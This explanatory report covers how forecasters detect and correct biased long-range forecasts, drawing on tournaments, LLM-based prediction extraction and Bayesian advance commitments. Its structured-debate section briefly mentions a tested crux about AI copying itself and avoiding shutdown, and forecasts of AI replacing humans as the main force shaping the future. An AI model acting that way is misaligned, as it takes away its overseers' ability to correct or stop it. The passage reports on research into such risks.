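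Statistical agencies often revise old data, so a past figure that changes without a note is not necessarily suspicious. If the official figure for that year changed too, the author was only matching the revision. If the official figure did not change, or if a chart disappears after its prediction fails, the change belongs in the record. A forecast that the publisher has dropped should stay in the table, because otherwise the worst failures disappear and the forecaster's average improves.

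### Using language models to find predictions

Reading forty years of reports by hand is slow, but language models can do part of the work. Kannan, Banafar and colleagues (2026), in *Do Companies Deliver on Their IPO Claims?*, tested how well ten models could find forward-looking claims in the documents that 50 companies filed before first selling shares to the public. Human annotators had already marked 5,066 such claims in those documents, and the models looked for the same ones.

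Gemma 4 31B found 83 per cent of the claims, more than any other model. But only 16 per cent of the passages it picked out were claims that the annotators had marked, so a person would have to read about 500 passages to find 83 real ones. This share, called precision, was no higher than 18 per cent for any model. The annotators kept only claims that at least two of three people had marked, so some of the passages counted as wrong may have been reasonable picks.

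The models did even worse at judging whether claims had come true, agreeing with the human verdict on between 18.1 and 44.1 per cent of 1,000 claims. People judged that companies had delivered on 36.9 per cent of the claims, so answering "delivered" every time would have beaten some of the models and come close to the best. None of the ten models was among the most capable available in late 2026, and stronger ones may do better.

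Kannan and colleagues' rules for human coding are useful whoever does the coding. They sort claims into delivered, partially delivered, not delivered, reversed and indeterminate. A claim can't count as "not delivered" before its deadline, and missing evidence makes it indeterminate rather than false. Applied to dated forecasts, these rules prevent a critic from declaring in 2026 that a prediction for 2030 is wrong.

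Models do much better on narrower questions. *Decoding Market Emotions in Cryptocurrency Tweets via Predictive Statement Classification* (2026) compared GPT-4o's labels with human labels for whether a tweet contained a prediction. It reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If the share of predictions was the same in the checked tweets as in the full collection, the labels agreed on about 88 per cent of the checked tweets. The instructions had to cover ambiguous cases such as "Will Bitcoin rise?", which counts as a prediction only if the author clearly implies an answer.

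*Price Dislocations, News Citations, and Epistemic Leverage on Polymarket* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to identify sentences in which news articles cite prediction market odds. Two people who could not see the model's labels checked 303 items, and about 98 per cent of the model's positive labels were right. They examined only what the model had flagged, so their check can't measure how many sentences it missed. Anyone who uses a model to compile a record of forecasts should also read a random sample of the pages in which it found none, because the record may otherwise contain only the predictions that were easiest to spot.

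### Traps in reading the record

Overlapping forecasts are not independent evidence of a failure to update. Sundquist's 61 traffic projections were all too high, but they came from only six reports, with 16 from the 1999 report and 13 from the 2002 report. All six reports projected traffic for 2012, so that one weak year adds six misses. Counting each report once leaves six misses, and even those were not independent, because the same recession affected all of them. The regressions have the same problem. Five-year forecasts issued every year for 15 years contain only three periods that do not overlap, so an analyst who treats them as 15 separate results will be far too confident.

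**Revised data.** Mankiw and Shapiro (1986), in *News or Noise?*, found large errors in the first estimates of American output. It is best to run each test twice, using the first estimates to check whether the forecaster responded to the figures available at the time, and the latest estimates to check how accurate the forecast was. The results can differ, as they did for the OBR's assumption of 1.3 per cent productivity growth, which looked too high for the 2010s until the September 2026 revision.

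Failing to find bias in a short record of forecasts does not show that there was none. Suppose a forecaster is biased enough for 70 per cent of errors to fall on one side. If we have ten independent forecasts and require nine errors on the same side before calling it bias, we will detect the bias only 15 per cent of the time. Detecting it 80 per cent of the time takes about 50 forecasts, which is more than many long-range forecasters will ever publish.

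A scenario can be tested as a forecast only if its publisher called it the most likely path or its conditions came true. The assumptions in other scenarios, such as the cost of solar panels, are still worth testing against what happened.

An analyst with 40 years of data can find a bias that a forecaster with five years could not have seen. The simulated forecasters that Farmer and colleagues built followed Bayes' rule exactly and still made persistent errors. A fairer test is to correct each forecast using only the errors known when it was published, then check whether the correction would have improved it. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) describes several such corrections, the simplest of which adds the average of the last few errors to the new forecast. For forecasts three years ahead, the latest usable error comes from a forecast made three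 years earlier. If the correction would have helped repeatedly, the forecaster was ignoring information available at the time.

Choosing which forecasts to test after seeing the errors can make forecasters look biased when they aren't. Someone who tests 20 unrelated, unbiased forecasters at the 5 per cent level has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one apparent bias. The starting year also matters. Sundquist's comparison begins with the 1999 report, shortly before traffic stopped growing at its earlier rate. States had predicted too little traffic during earlier booms, so a record that went back far enough would probably include forecasts that were too low as well as too high. The safest course is to choose the forecasters, years and tests before looking at the errors, and to publish that choice, as Levy and Peart did with their list of textbooks.

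## What helps forecasters give up a failed model?

Forecasters who learn that their errors follow a pattern can still explain the pattern away. Several remedies are meant to make that harder, and researchers have tested some much better than others.

### Saying in advance what would change the forecast

A forecaster can make an advance commitment by publishing which result, by which date, would change the model, and by how much. In his reputational bets, Tetlock asked experts for the probabilities that such a commitment requires, but he did so privately.

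Suppose that in January 2027 a forecaster thinks it 80 per cent likely that productivity will grow by 2 per cent a year in the long run, and 20 per cent likely that it will grow by 1 per cent. The published forecast is the weighted average, 1.8 per cent. Yearly growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each year is independent of the others. If growth from 2027 to 2031 averages x per cent, Bayes' rule gives

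new odds on the 2 per cent trend = 4 × e^(5x − 7.5)

The commitment could then read: "In spring 2032 we will average the official growth figures for 2027 to 2031 and take our new long-run forecast from this table. If statisticians later revise the figures, we will redo the calculation. We will not adjust for recessions or energy prices, because our estimate of yearly variation already includes them."

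| Average growth, 2027–2031 | Probability of the 2 per cent trend | New forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 98% | 2.0% |
| 1.5% | 80% | 1.8% |
| 1.0% | 25% | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 3% | 1.0% |

The sentence about recessions matters most because it rules out the most likely excuses. A forecaster who thinks a banking crisis should count separately has to say so in 2027 rather than wait until 2032.

Five years is a long wait, but a shorter test would be weak. If the long-run rate really is 1 per cent, the forecaster will favour it 69 per cent of the time after five years of data, but only 19 per cent of the time after one year.

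No study seems to have tested whether forecasters keep such commitments. Tetlock's results are discouraging, since even foxes revised their beliefs much less than their earlier answers required, though they had not promised to revise them.

Scientists are in a similar position when they join an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers with conflicting theories design a study together to test them. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34 per cent said beliefs had shifted, 24 per cent said they had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Nobody said the results favoured the other side, and five thought their opponents had changed too little. Isch and colleagues know of no project in which one side openly admitted thorough defeat.

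Some of these results really were mixed, so no one had to concede. The survey also relies on self-reports, and nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied.

Even when people honour their commitment to a test, the test may be a weak one. *The role of active inference in conscious awareness*, which reports on a collaboration between rival sides, warns that a test acceptable to all of them may concern only a peripheral prediction. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) propose that rival schools negotiate bets on the issues that divide them, with public scorecards to give them a reason to honour the bets.

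### What forecasting tournaments show

From 2011 to 2015 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, ran tournaments in which volunteers put probabilities on geopolitical events. The Good Judgment Project, a university team that included Tetlock, won. It scored each forecast with the Brier score, which for a yes-or-no question is

Brier score = 2 × (1 − p)²

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. A perfect forecast scores 0, an even bet scores 0.5 and the worst possible forecast scores 2.

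The project randomly assigned some volunteers to a training course that took less than an hour. The course taught them to look up how often similar events had happened before, to average independent estimates, and to revise their forecasts by as much as the evidence warranted. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Developing expert political judgment*, found that trained forecasters scored 6 to 12 per cent better than untrained ones in each of the four years. The yearly samples ranged from 213 to 399 people. In the second year, the average score was 0.34 with training and 0.39 without (lower scores are better).

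This is good evidence that training helps, but it doesn't show whether public scores do, because both groups could see their scores and rankings. Volunteers who came back for another year did not do significantly better than newcomers, so a year of seeing one's own scores probably doesn't help much.

In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied how 515 of the project's volunteers changed their forecasts on 481 questions. They used each person's updating habits on half of the questions to predict that person's accuracy on the other half. The average person made two forecasts per question and changed the probability by 20 percentage points at a time.

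| Habit | Less than usual | Average | More than usual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Size of each change | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| Re-entering the same forecast | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.37 |

The table gives the predicted Brier score for an untrained forecaster, where "less" and "more" mean one standard deviation below and above the average. People who made frequent small changes did best.

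Telling forecasters to make smaller changes to their forecasts would be a mistake. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each change had been up to 30 per cent smaller or larger. Smaller changes made the scores up to 4 per cent worse, while larger ones made them about 0.3 per cent better. People who made small changes did well mainly because their first forecasts were good and needed little correction. People who updated often started out no better than anyone else but improved over time.

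A forecaster who starts from a failed trend line needs to make a large change, or many small ones in the same direction. The growth gap behind Samuelson's later dates for the Soviet economy to overtake the American one changed by only a few tenths of a percentage point between editions, and it was wrong every time.

### Do these results apply to trends of decades?

Half of the tournament questions closed within 81 days, and the average person in the sample attempted 113 of them, but someone who forecasts growth over twenty years will see two or three results in a career. Atanasov and colleagues also caution that their findings may not hold where large shifts are much more common.

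There is little evidence about longer periods. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, looked for the track record of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. It concluded in *How feasible is long-range forecasting* that most were too vague to score or did not state how confident the forecaster was.

Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts that people had made in 1988 and 1997 for up to 25 years ahead. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting border changes. Accuracy fell faster with time on topics where expertise gave no advantage in the short run, which suggests that short-range skill is some guide to long-range skill. But the samples were small, the researchers chose topics that change slowly, and they measured how accurate long-range forecasts were rather than how well people revise them.

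The results of a tournament on threats to humanity are less encouraging. *Assessing near-term accuracy in the existential risk persuasion tournament* covers the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Superforecasters, whom the Good Judgment Project had picked for their accuracy on short-term questions, did about as well as specialists, and both groups still underestimated how fast AI would progress.

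### Structured debate

In the same tournament, superforecasters and specialists discussed the risks for four months and had incentives to share their best arguments, but neither group materially changed the other's views (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*).

Rosenberg and colleagues then tried a more intensive version, which they published in *Risk Analysis* in 2025. They recruited 11 people who were sceptical of the risk from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 specialists who were concerned about it. For eight weeks in 2023 the participants read background material, argued online and met by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

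The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports how two groups changed their forecasts of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics' median probability rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, and the concerned group's fell from 25 to 20 per cent. Many participants said that something other than the arguments had changed their forecasts.

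Misunderstanding doesn't explain this, because each group could summarise the other's arguments well. The groups disagreed mainly about the distant future. Both thought it about 90 per cent likely that AI would outperform humans at most economically relevant thinking by 2100. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

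They also started from different precedents. Sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones. The Good Judgment Project's training tells people to look for similar cases, but not how to decide which cases are similar.

Participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds as much as possible. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could, for example, copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups. These cruxes work as advance commitments, but nobody will know until about 2030 whether participants keep them.

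With so few new facts to learn, people who changed their minds only a little weren't necessarily being stubborn. Disputes about growth should be easier to settle, because a forecaster who expects 2 per cent and one who expects 1 per cent disagree about next year's figure as well as the distant future.

### Rival models and combined forecasts

Levy and Peart blamed the failed Soviet forecasts partly on the lack of a competing model. An agency can easily supply one by printing a second forecast, based on recent growth, next to its main one in every edition. Readers could then see which had been more accurate, and the agency would have the competing model it needs to apply Bayes' rule.

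Another option is to combine the two forecasts. Mellers and colleagues partly credit the Good Judgment Project's success to algorithms that combined its volunteers' forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues review research which found that giving more weight to people with good records improved the combined forecast further, and that small groups chosen for their records can beat larger ones.

Combining forecasts cancels out errors that differ between forecasters, but not those they share. If n forecasters share a bias b and each adds independent noise of typical size s, the average forecast has

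typical error = √(b² + s²/n)

If all forecasters share an error of 1 point and each also has an independent error of typically 1 point, one forecaster is typically off by 1.41 points and the average of ten by 1.05. Adding more forecasters can't bring this below 1, because averaging doesn't reduce the error they share. Most forecasters of British productivity expected the old trend to return, so averaging their forecasts would have helped little.

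Combining different methods helps more. The table shows the typical error in predicting average growth over the next five years. It uses the example from the section on British productivity, in which yearly noise is 1 point and average growth may fall from 2.2 to 0.5 per cent.

| Basis of the forecast | If nothing has shifted | After the fall |
|---|---|---|
| Old average | 0.45 points | 1.76 points |
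| Average of last two years | 0.84 points | 0.84 points |
| Equal mix of the two | 0.57 points | 1.02 points |

The mix is never the most accurate of the three, but it is never far off. It is the best choice by average squared error for anyone who puts the chance of a shift between about 6 and 52 per cent.

Unlike the OBR's halfway rule, a mix of forecasts should shift weight towards whichever method has recently done better. The agency should still publish the separate forecasts so readers can see which one is failing.

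### Reviews, and the risk of chasing noise

The evidence for error reviews is thin. In the last year of the tournaments, trained forecasters could tick a box to show which principle they had used for a forecast. The 88 explanations marked "post-mortem analysis" accompanied forecasts with by far the worst scores. As Chang and colleagues point out, this is probably because people examine their errors after doing badly, so we can't tell from these scores whether the reviews helped.

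A review doesn't guarantee a better forecast, as Samuelson's 1967 note on the first missed forecasts about the Soviet Union shows. A review is more useful if it states what the forecaster is doing differently, as the OBR's 2026 evaluation did for energy prices, because readers can check that change against the next forecast.

Thwaites and Christensen propose that the OBR review its productivity assumption every year, which would at least stop it from going unexamined. Nobody seems to have tested such schedules, and the tournament results support them only indirectly, because they show that frequent updaters improved over time. A yearly review can also become a formality, and tournament forecasters who often re-entered the same number did slightly worse than the rest.

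Requiring a new number every year would create the opposite problem, because forecasters would revise their estimates even when the true rate hadn't changed. Suppose the long-run growth rate stays constant and yearly growth varies around it by 1 point. A forecaster who moves a tenth of the way towards each new figure will typically be 0.23 points from the true rate, and one who moves halfway will be 0.58 points from it.

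Atanasov and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Fildes and others in which experts adjusted forecasts from statistical models. Large adjustments improved the forecasts, but small ones made them worse. The experts may have made small adjustments partly to show they were paying attention, and a forecaster who must revise every year would be tempted to do the same.

Automatic triggers can also force needless revisions or miss a real bias. If a rule forces a revision whenever the last two errors fall on the same side, an unbiased forecaster with independent errors would trigger it half the time. Requiring five errors on the same side cuts the false alarms to one in 16, but if a forecaster is a full point too high and the noise has a standard deviation of 1 point, any five errors will trigger the rule only 42 per cent of the time. It is safer to require forecasters to publish the calculation every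 year and let them keep the forecast when the calculation supports it.
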